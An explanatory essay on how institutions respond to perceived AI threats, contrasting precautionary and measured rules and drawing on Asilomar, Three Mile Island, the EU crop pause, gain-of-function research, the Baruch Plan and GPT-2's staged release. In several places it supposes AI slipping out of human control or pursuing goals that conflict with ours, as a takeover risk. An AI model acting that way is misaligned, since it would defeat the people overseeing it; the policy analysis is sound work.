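# How governments, companies and the public respond to perceived threats from AI: pauses, measured rules and inaction

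## What counts as a precautionary response and what as a measured one

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as translating text, recognising faces or writing software. Since about 2015, researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned that these systems could do serious harm. Some of these harms, like biased loan decisions and faked video, are already visible. Others have never happened, and the most serious is that humanity loses control of AI and dies out. Governments, companies and the public have responded very differently to much the same warnings.

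A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Lawmakers find it a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

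### The range of responses

An institution that fears some use of AI can do nothing, forbid it for good, or choose one of several steps in between.

| Response | What it requires of developers | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Nothing beyond existing law | US agencies in the late 2010s applying older rules to medical AI, automated trading and driverless cars |
| Voluntary commitment | Keeping a public promise that no law enforces | Seven companies' pledge to the White House in July 2023 to test models before release |
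| Disclosure duty | Telling users or officials certain facts | The EU rule that people must know when they are talking to a chatbot |
| Threshold rule | Extra duties above a stated level | EU duties for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Licensing | Getting permission first | The proposal by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in May 2023 that a US agency license the most capable models |
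| Pause | Stopping for a set time or until a condition is met | The open letter of March 2023 asking for six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 |
| Ban | Stopping with no planned end | The EU prohibition on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour |

Three of these examples come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, so sorting governments into those for and against regulation can be misleading.

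Whether a response is precautionary or measured depends on how it relates to the evidence, not on how severe it is. A precautionary response restricts an activity before anyone has proved harm, because the harm might be grave or irreversible. A measured response scales action to the available evidence and changes as more comes in. A short pause based only on suspicion is therefore precautionary, while a permanent ban on a use with many documented victims may be measured. Threshold rules are harder to classify, since lawmakers write them before any harm occurs but they apply only once a model reaches the stated level. Inaction, which leaves an activity under existing law, can be deliberate or result from a failure to decide.

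### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The reasoning behind precaution comes from environmental law, and West Germany built policy on an early version of it in the 1970s. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the weak form of precaution, because it is limited to such threats and measures and leaves open who has to prove what. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds nothing objectionable in this form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). People buy smoke alarms, after all, without proof that their house will burn. The weak form is useful mainly against people who demand certainty before spending anything, a position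 nearly a fifth of Americans took on global warming in a 1998 poll.

Strong wordings are older than the Rio text. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted a World Charter for Nature under which activities should not proceed while their possible harms are not fully understood. The widely publicised version comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precaution whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Unlike the Rio text, it does not limit precaution to threats of serious damage or mention cost. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, went further in 2002, telling a US Senate subcommittee that an activity that carries a risk of significant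 damage must wait until science shows that the damage will not occur.

Both forms have since been applied well beyond pollution. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, traces the AI Act's testing of high-risk uses to precaution's place in the EU's treaties since 1992. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle, as a matter of international law, to the threat that AI might pose to human existence. Under the weak form, a government needs a credible reason to restrict a frontier model. Under the strong form, the developer has to show that the model is safe. It is hard to see how any developer could, since a general-purpose model has endless uses, so in practice the strong form would work much like a ban.

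Sunstein rejects the strong form because it gives no direction, not because it is too cautious. Every option carries risks. A government that halts AI development to rule out a disaster also delays whatever medicines or safer roads AI would have brought, and some people will die because of the delay. If a possible threat to health is enough to trigger the rule, the rule forbids both halting development and continuing it. He argues that people find the rule workable only because they notice some risks, often the new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

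One reply is that the risks on the two sides may differ greatly in size, and Sunstein himself came to accept a version of this. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators take special precautions against worst cases that could be catastrophic. The most extreme form of precaution is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called this a terrible idea for regulation in general, but an attractive one in a few situations, for example where the worst case is very bad and not improbable.

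AI may be a harder case, since it is not clear that anyone can put a probability on the disaster. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Sunstein argued in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that even then, a regulator can often say how much worse the worst case is than the other bad ones, and what society would lose by ruling it out. If the loss is small, he argued, the regulator should rule out the worst case. He thinks that doing so with AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

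Matthew Tokson, also a law professor, treats AI as a prime case for maximin in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He and Sunstein probably disagree less than they seem to, because they have different measures in mind. Sunstein considers the burden of removing the worst case completely. Tokson's example is a much lighter measure, the Californian bill SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for developers of frontier models. Maximin is easy to accept when the precautions are light. Anyone who wants a long pause or a ban has to argue about the burden it would impose, so it makes little sense to ask whether precaution is justified without naming the precaution.

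### The innovation principle

Industry responded to the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle". From 2013 the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, a group of large companies, pressed the EU to assess and address how every rule it proposes would affect innovation. Critics saw the principle as a lobbying device for neutralising precaution. Read narrowly, though, it only requires officials to consider a restriction's disadvantages, including the benefits it would prevent.

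The strong version is called permissionless innovation, which means allowing new technology by default and dealing with problems as they appear. *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues for it by citing deaths caused by delay. It blames slow US approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol in the 1980s for as many as 15,000 deaths, and it cites a model in which holding back driverless cars by 5% leads to 15,500 extra road deaths, and by 25% to 112,400. The car figures depend on the cars turning out much safer than human drivers, a forecast that was no firmer at the time than many of the fears the piece dismisses. Still, delay can kill people, and nobody can identify them afterwards. The piece also makes an exception for "killer robots" and other existential threats, which it says may need more serious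 control, and a good part of the AI dispute is about such threats.

A regulator can follow the weak forms of both principles, because both accept that the losses on each side are finite and can be compared. The regulator then weighs two possible mistakes. The strong forms are incompatible, because each treats one kind of loss as too great to trade for any benefit.

### Two errors and a break-even point

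A regulator who must decide before the evidence is complete may restrict a harmless technology (a false positive) or permit a harmful one (a false negative). Unless the evidence improves, reducing one kind of error increases the other. How readily to restrict depends on how bad each error would be, how likely harm seemed at the outset, and how well current science can tell a dangerous technology from a safe one. If wrongly permitting the technology would be far worse than wrongly restricting it, the regulator should restrict it now without waiting for proof, as the weak precautionary principle recommends. If wrongly restricting it would be far worse, the regulator should permit it now, as the weak innovation principle recommends. Between those extremes, it is best to keep watching and testing.

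The same reasoning helps explain why opinion on AI splits so sharply. When tests cannot distinguish dangerous AI from safe AI, people learn nothing by watching and testing, so they have no reason to choose that middle position. One person may then want to stop and another to go ahead, even if they differ only slightly on how bad it would be to stop safe AI or allow dangerous AI.

Some simple arithmetic shows what a pause has to achieve. Suppose it costs 10, in any unit, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost 1,000. Without the pause the expected loss is 1,000 times the chance of disaster. With the pause it is 10 plus 1,000 times the new, lower chance. The pause therefore pays once it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 10/1,000, or 1 percentage point. (This leaves out option value, what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known.)

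It is the drop in the chance that counts here, and not the chance itself. Take three people who accept both costs:

- One thinks a pause would cut the risk from 5% to 3%. It saves 20 for an outlay of 10, so she is in favour.
- Another thinks it would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.3%. It saves 2, so he is against.
- The third puts the risk at 20% but expects foreign rivals to carry on regardless, so that a pause changes nothing. She is the most frightened of the three, and she is against it too.

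No argument about the value of human life or of economic growth would settle this disagreement, because they do not differ on either.

Researchers disagree about whether the probability of extinction through AI can be estimated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argued in 2024 that such an extinction is so unlike any past event that history gives no basis for an estimate, and that the state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that the scenario breaks into three parts that do have precedents: someone builds AI more capable than humans, its goals turn out to conflict with ours, and a less capable species loses out to a more capable one. Multiplying the estimates for each part gives an overall probability, but modest disagreements about the parts can produce very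 different results. Estimates of 50%, 20% and 10% give a risk of 1%, while estimates of 80%, 50% and 50% give 20%. The precedents are also only loosely similar to the scenario, and the last one compares AI to invasive animals.

A regulator can sometimes decide without an exact figure. Sunstein points out that a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million is worth adopting if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. This method fails when the possible harm ranges from nothing to human extinction and the possible benefit from nothing to trillions of dollars, which is roughly how the two sides describe advanced AI.

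### Measured action and its own way of failing

In Sunstein's account, a measured response grows with the evidence of harm. Weak evidence justifies more research, somewhat stronger evidence justifies making the risk public, and still stronger evidence justifies controls. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser add that lawmakers should expect to be wrong about what to fear. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They propose that lawmakers legislate anyway, keep gathering evidence and revise the rules, since "not acting is not just a pause but a decision".

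One practical form of this is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of limited length and scale from which both the regulator and the company learn. The AI Act requires EU member states to set up sandboxes. They suit a product with a known purpose, such as software that reads medical scans, better than a frontier model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. AEI prefers rules for particular applications of language models to general ones for much the same reason.

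When measured action fails, it is usually because it comes too late. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025) examine the AI Act in light of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its harms but hard to change by the time they are clear. They think the Act is early and flexible enough to escape the dilemma. That is a hopeful view, given cases like asbestos, where governments waited for evidence and acted after much of the damage was done. Tightening rules as evidence grows works when harm builds up slowly and people can undo it, but if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself, stricter rules come too late to prevent it.

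Revising a law under pressure from a trading partner is not the kind of flexibility that a measured response requires. In late 2025 the European Commission announced that it would rewrite parts of the AI Act before the Act was fully in force. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser defend changing rules as knowledge improves, but they also report that observers saw American pressure behind this change.

### Why the threat is "perceived"

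A perceived threat may be real, but institutions can act only on what they believe about it. They also act on what others will blame them for, and too little caution can draw very different blame from too much. A drug agency that approves a harmful medicine will face its victims in court and in the newspapers, while patients who die waiting for a good medicine mostly never learn that it could have saved them. The agency's officials therefore have reason to be cautious whatever the probabilities of harm and benefit. A minister who expects blame for losing an industry to a foreign rival has reason to be less cautious.

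A stated fear does not always reveal the motive. Sunstein notes that European farmers have invoked precaution against genetically modified crops partly to keep out American competitors, and that well-organised businesses exploit the public's wish for certainty when they want to avoid a rule. A country's level of caution also varies by risk. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease.

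## How earlier technologies were paused or left alone, 1974 to 2017

Between 1974 and 2017, scientists, companies and governments halted work on four feared technologies: gene splicing, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. An attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree. Social scientists have several theories about why institutions restrict some risks and not others. These cases show how well the theories work, and each theory has implications for AI.

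### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object. Berg's group might put the new DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared this could give people cancer. Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made splicing DNA easy, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991).

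The request for a pause came from the people who wanted to do the research. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer, so the pause was precautionary. Nobody had the power to enforce it, but scientists everywhere complied, including many who thought the fears exaggerated.

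The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. For three days they argued about which experiments needed which precautions. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold them liable if anyone fell ill, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their rules. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over", and by lunch they had approved a provisional set of safety rules, with four or five people voting against. The day after, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, adopted the rules for the laboratories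 the NIH funded.

After the precautionary pause, the NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they matched precautions to the hazard. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and a shower on the way out. They also set three levels of biological containment, which meant working with weakened bacteria. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and the NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978.

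The fears turned out to be mistaken, so the case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years without a documented hazard to public health. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the scientists would have shut down much of their field over a danger that looked serious but was unproved. Berg's committee had kept its list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. Several of those involved later said that researchers tended to see the risk in everyone's experiments except their own.

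The Collingridge dilemma is one explanation for why it was so easy to stop. As the British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its harms. The molecular biologists acted early, accepted that they might be wrong, and wrote rules they could loosen.

Controlling the research became harder later. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, but Congress passed no bill to control the research. Berg told Grace that people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products. If the dilemma holds for AI, limits will be easiest to impose on uses that few people depend on, and resistance will grow with investment even as the evidence of harm improves. In *If Anything Can Happen,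 It Certainly Will*, the zoologist and historian Cobb (2025) thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until its harms become overwhelming.

### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a mechanical failure and operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but nobody died. Many people date the decline of American nuclear power from the accident. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey considers this "received wisdom" too simple.

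Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered 41 in 1973 and two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. The cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, and the average construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Growth in US energy consumption had also fallen, from 7% a year to between 1% and 2%, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, which puts the number of cancelled reactors at about 120. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of the cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

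Public fear and economics both helped stop nuclear power. Stricter regulation had caused part of the rise in costs, and safety and environmental objections had caused part of the delay. A utility that turned down a reactor in 1980 because of its cost was therefore responding, in part, to earlier public fear.

In May 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, tens of thousands of protesters marched in Washington to demand an end to nuclear power, but neither Congress nor President Carter agreed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did stop issuing operating licences while it reviewed its own practices. It resumed with a licence for low-power testing in February 1980 and one for full power that August, under stricter safety requirements. Utilities also stopped ordering new reactors for roughly three decades, though no law required it and each decided separately. The undamaged reactor at Three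 Mile Island restarted in 1985 and, as Physics Today reports, supplied electricity until 2019.

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, offers the best-known explanation of why a nuclear accident that killed nobody had such a large effect on public opinion. Experts tend to judge a risk by how many people it kills each year. Other people also respond to dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard could kill many people at once and those exposed cannot control it. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scores high on both. When Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. People also wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

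If Slovic is right, public support for limits on AI should depend more on fear of losing control than on the number of victims, and daily use should reduce the part of the fear that comes from unfamiliarity. But the comparison with nuclear power may overstate how strongly people will oppose AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that people learned to fear nuclear technology from Hiroshima, Nagasaki, films of hydrogen bomb tests and Chernobyl. AI has no equivalent images and may never have any.

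In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such an event pushes a problem up the agenda and helps groups that were already complaining about it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had this effect on safety regulation in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its oversight of operators and plants. But governments can respond differently to the same event. France, which had a state-owned electricity company and little oil or gas of its own, kept building reactors after 1979. If this account is right, governments will probably regulate AI in bursts after visible accidents, and the new rules will mostly address whatever went wrong. Harms that are slow, or that only specialists can see, will probably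 lead to much less regulation.

### Europe stops approving modified crops

After approving a genetically modified crop in October 1998, the European Union did not approve another for more than five years, although no law required it to stop. Environmental campaigners had been asking for a halt, and in June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. Together they had enough votes to do so.

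The EU's pause was conditional on labelling and tracing rules, which it passed in 2003. That year the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the pause. The European Commission approved a genetically modified sweetcorn in May 2004, and two years later a WTO panel ruled that the pause had caused undue delay, without deciding whether modified crops were safe. Several countries kept national bans anyway, and since 2015 EU law has allowed any member state to forbid the growing of modified crops on its territory, so for many European farmers the pause has in effect become a ban.

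A series of alarming stories about genetically modified crops had appeared, though no one had shown that the crops made people ill. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, a result the Royal Society later judged unsound. In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from modified maize killed monarch caterpillars in the laboratory; later field studies found the danger negligible. British newspapers wrote of "Frankenstein food", and supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands.

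Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described this kind of process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call availability. Each report of a danger makes examples easier to recall, so more people believe in it and talk about it, and their talk persuades others. Some doubters keep quiet because they do not want to seem callous. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this can start or feed a cascade. The supermarkets, for instance, could have reason to remove modified soya without believing it was harmful, if they expected customers to leave once a rival removed it first.

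A cascade can form around a real danger as well as an imaginary one. British ministers assured people for years that beef from cattle with mad cow disease was safe to eat, then had to admit in March 1996 that it had probably infected people with a fatal brain disease. When the first shipments of modified American soya reached Europe later that year, consumers had good reason to distrust official reassurance about food. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting when people will react than for judging whether their reaction is justified. It implies that fear of AI should rise and fall with the amount of coverage, even when the evidence has not changed, and that reassurance should spread the same way.

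Berg noticed that European countries that kept modified plants out of their food still accepted medicines made with the same techniques. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests why. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake mostly will not, because each member can leave the work to others. Diabetics who need insulin and the companies that sell it care a great deal about these medicines. Shoppers gained almost nothing they could notice from herbicide-resistant soya, so in Europe hardly anyone outside the seed industry had a reason to defend it.

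The seed companies lost for more than five years, although by Olson's argument alone they should have prevailed over millions of unorganised shoppers. They lost partly because organised interests also opposed them, including supermarkets with brands to protect and farmers who feared American competition. In the United States, where growers and seed companies wanted the same thing, there was no halt. By Olson's logic, AI companies will usually outorganise the general public, and the rules they accept may suit them, which is how regulatory capture happens. The exceptions should be restrictions with organised backers, such as a trade union, an industry that AI threatens, or residents who do not want a particular building next to them.

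### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research here means altering a virus in ways that may make it more deadly or contagious, usually to learn how a pandemic could start. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

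That pause ended with little resolved, and critics, including other scientists, kept calling for limits. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the White House announced that the government would stop funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

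The pause lasted just over three years. It applied only to federal money, and the NIH let some of the affected projects resume early. Meanwhile, an advisory board of scientists considered the risks and benefits and recommended closer review of the most dangerous experiments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. It introduced a procedure under which a panel of officials would review such proposals before the NIH paid for them. The other halts ended in much the same way, once rules for the work had been set at Asilomar, at the NRC and in Brussels.

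The accidents had nothing to do with gain-of-function research, but fear of blame may explain why officials acted on it then. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. Before 2014, an official who allowed these experiments ran a small risk of blame. After a summer of embarrassing headlines, an escaped flu virus would have been very hard to explain. A pause carried little risk for officials, because it upset only a few virologists and any victims of a delayed vaccine would be hard to identify. Cobb adds that the research had no commercial implications, so no industry stood ready to blame the White House for stopping it. The review panel also spread responsibility for any later approval among several officials. This explanation is based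 on the timing and the officials' incentives; the officials themselves gave safety as their reason.

Officials weigh blame differently with AI, because it has a large industry and they can expect to be blamed for holding it back. If Weaver is right, they will choose inaction or voluntary commitments for as long as they seem more likely to be blamed for lost jobs, lost investment or a lost lead over a rival country than for harm from AI. After a serious accident they would quickly reverse course, probably by taking visible steps that leave the difficult decisions to a committee or an agency.

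### When rivals could not agree: the Baruch Plan

The White House could end funding for an experiment in Wisconsin but had no power to prevent one in another country. Governments had faced the same problem with atomic weapons after the Second World War. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls agreed afterwards. The two countries never agreed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

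*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Those that examine the Baruch Plan attribute its failure to the early Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Several also argue that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. This suspicion had some basis, since the US Atomic Energy Act, passed while the plan was under negotiation, forbade sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy.

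Surprisingly, this radical plan got a serious hearing. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the US government, helps explain why. Kingdon argued that change happens when people recognise a problem, somebody has already worked out a proposal, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called these moments policy windows, and they close quickly. In this case, the problem was the bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had worked out the proposal by the spring of 1946, and for a year or two the mood was favourable enough for leaders to discuss it. But favourable conditions in Washington were of limited use without similar conditions in Moscow at the same time.

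Kingdon's account suggests that a shock involving AI will help whichever proposals are already written, including ones that seemed extreme a month earlier. An international agreement also requires rival governments to want it at the same time, on terms that do not lock in one government's lead. This can happen late, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them.

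### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Many people who want a pause in AI cite Asilomar, but it is probably the least suitable of these precedents. It involved "a very tiny number of people", the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), and he doubts that such a meeting could succeed now even in biology, where the tools have become cheap and common. Berg himself thought the model would fail wherever economic interests or deeply held values divided the participants. In 1975 the experts also settled the question largely among themselves. A group called Science for the People asked in an open letter to the meeting that the moratorium continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

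Less money was at stake in 1975 than in AI, but there was some. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. If this had come out, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. In AI, the financial interests have been public from early on.

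The most important difference between these cases and AI is the source of funding. The NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules, and the White House could impose the 2014 pause, because American researchers in those fields depended on federal grants. No single funder has that power over AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone. In 2023 campaigners asked private companies for a six-month pause, which no official could have obtained by withholding a grant.

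The other technologies were easier to block than AI. An American reactor takes years to build and cannot run without a licence. A European government can stop a shipload of maize at a port. Software crosses borders at almost no cost, and in most countries a developer needs nobody's permission to release it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that restrictions strong enough to hold back AI's economic effects would generally need lasting cooperation among the world's governments, and perhaps control over many scattered developers. They doubt this is feasible, because the potential gains from advanced AI are so large and the cost of training a model is falling so quickly.

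The moratorium of 1974 held only among scientists who worked in the open. A Soviet delegate told the Asilomar meeting that scientists could remain united in a politically divided world. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation were involved. A similar suspicion of China is now one of the main arguments against pausing AI.

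Some of the differences make restraint easier. A profit motive doesn't always stop companies from taking precautions. In the 1970s they had no legal duty to follow the NIH guidelines, but Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Training a frontier model also takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms can afford. Vermeer argues that governments have controlled nuclear technology mainly through physical things they can monitor, such as uranium and weapons tests, because knowledge is much harder to contain. If governments can control AI through chips in the same way, they may have to watch fewer companies than the number of laboratories that stopped work in 1974. That advantage will shrink if many more developers can afford to train frontier models.

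## The first restrictions on AI, 2015 to 2022

The first bans on AI were city and state restrictions on face recognition, which some police forces were already using. AI's most famous critics worried about a different danger, losing control of very capable AI, and people who shared that fear mostly asked for more research.

### Research and principles for a distant danger

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research on making AI do "what we want them to do", and doesn't ask anyone to stop or slow down. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists over 70 signatories on 11 January. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, gave $10 million for research grants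 that week, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The letter eventually had 11,251 signatories, including the founders of DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The request was mild partly because the signatories disagreed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was looking for common ground between people who thought superintelligence could destroy humanity and researchers who thought the press was exaggerating the risks. Both groups could support research, which placed no burden on AI companies. The request was also measured, because nobody in 2015 knew what a dangerous system would look like and there was little specific to forbid.

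Two years later the institute held another conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) have 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Some of the 23 principles are demanding, such as those calling for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and for strict controls on AI that can improve or copy itself. But no one is assigned to check compliance, and there is no penalty for violations. Under another principle, efforts to reduce a risk should match its "expected impact", so a developer who expects little harm can sign and do very little. The NIH could use its funding to enforce the biologists' 1975 rules, but the AI principles depended on the goodwill of people who were starting to compete with each other.

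### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no product on sale, restricted the release of its language model GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model, which OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version. The decision was precautionary, as OpenAI had no cases of such misuse to cite. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

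The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released it in four steps during 2019:

- **February:** a version with 124 million parameters.
- **May:** 355 million. OpenAI judged that many others could already train a model this capable. It also gave selected partners the two larger versions to study.
- **August:** 774 million. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of people in one test group found its articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times.
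- **November:** the full 1.5 billion.

Academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without providing evidence. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute also chose a staged release for a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The charge of hype is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI got a great deal of attention from a restriction that cost it no sales. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need precedents for handling more dangerous research, and that OpenAI was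 creating one.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Terrorism researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the model's text, which was not enough to rely on alone. People surveyed rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI treated the small increase since August as a reason to release the full model. This is a weak argument, because a developer could justify a large increase in risk by taking it in small enough steps.

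The lack of misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to wait. GPT-2 may have been harmless, or people may have misused it less because they could not get the best version. Waiting much longer would probably have achieved little. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated its work, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. One independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI had expected replication from the start and wanted only to gain time for discussion.

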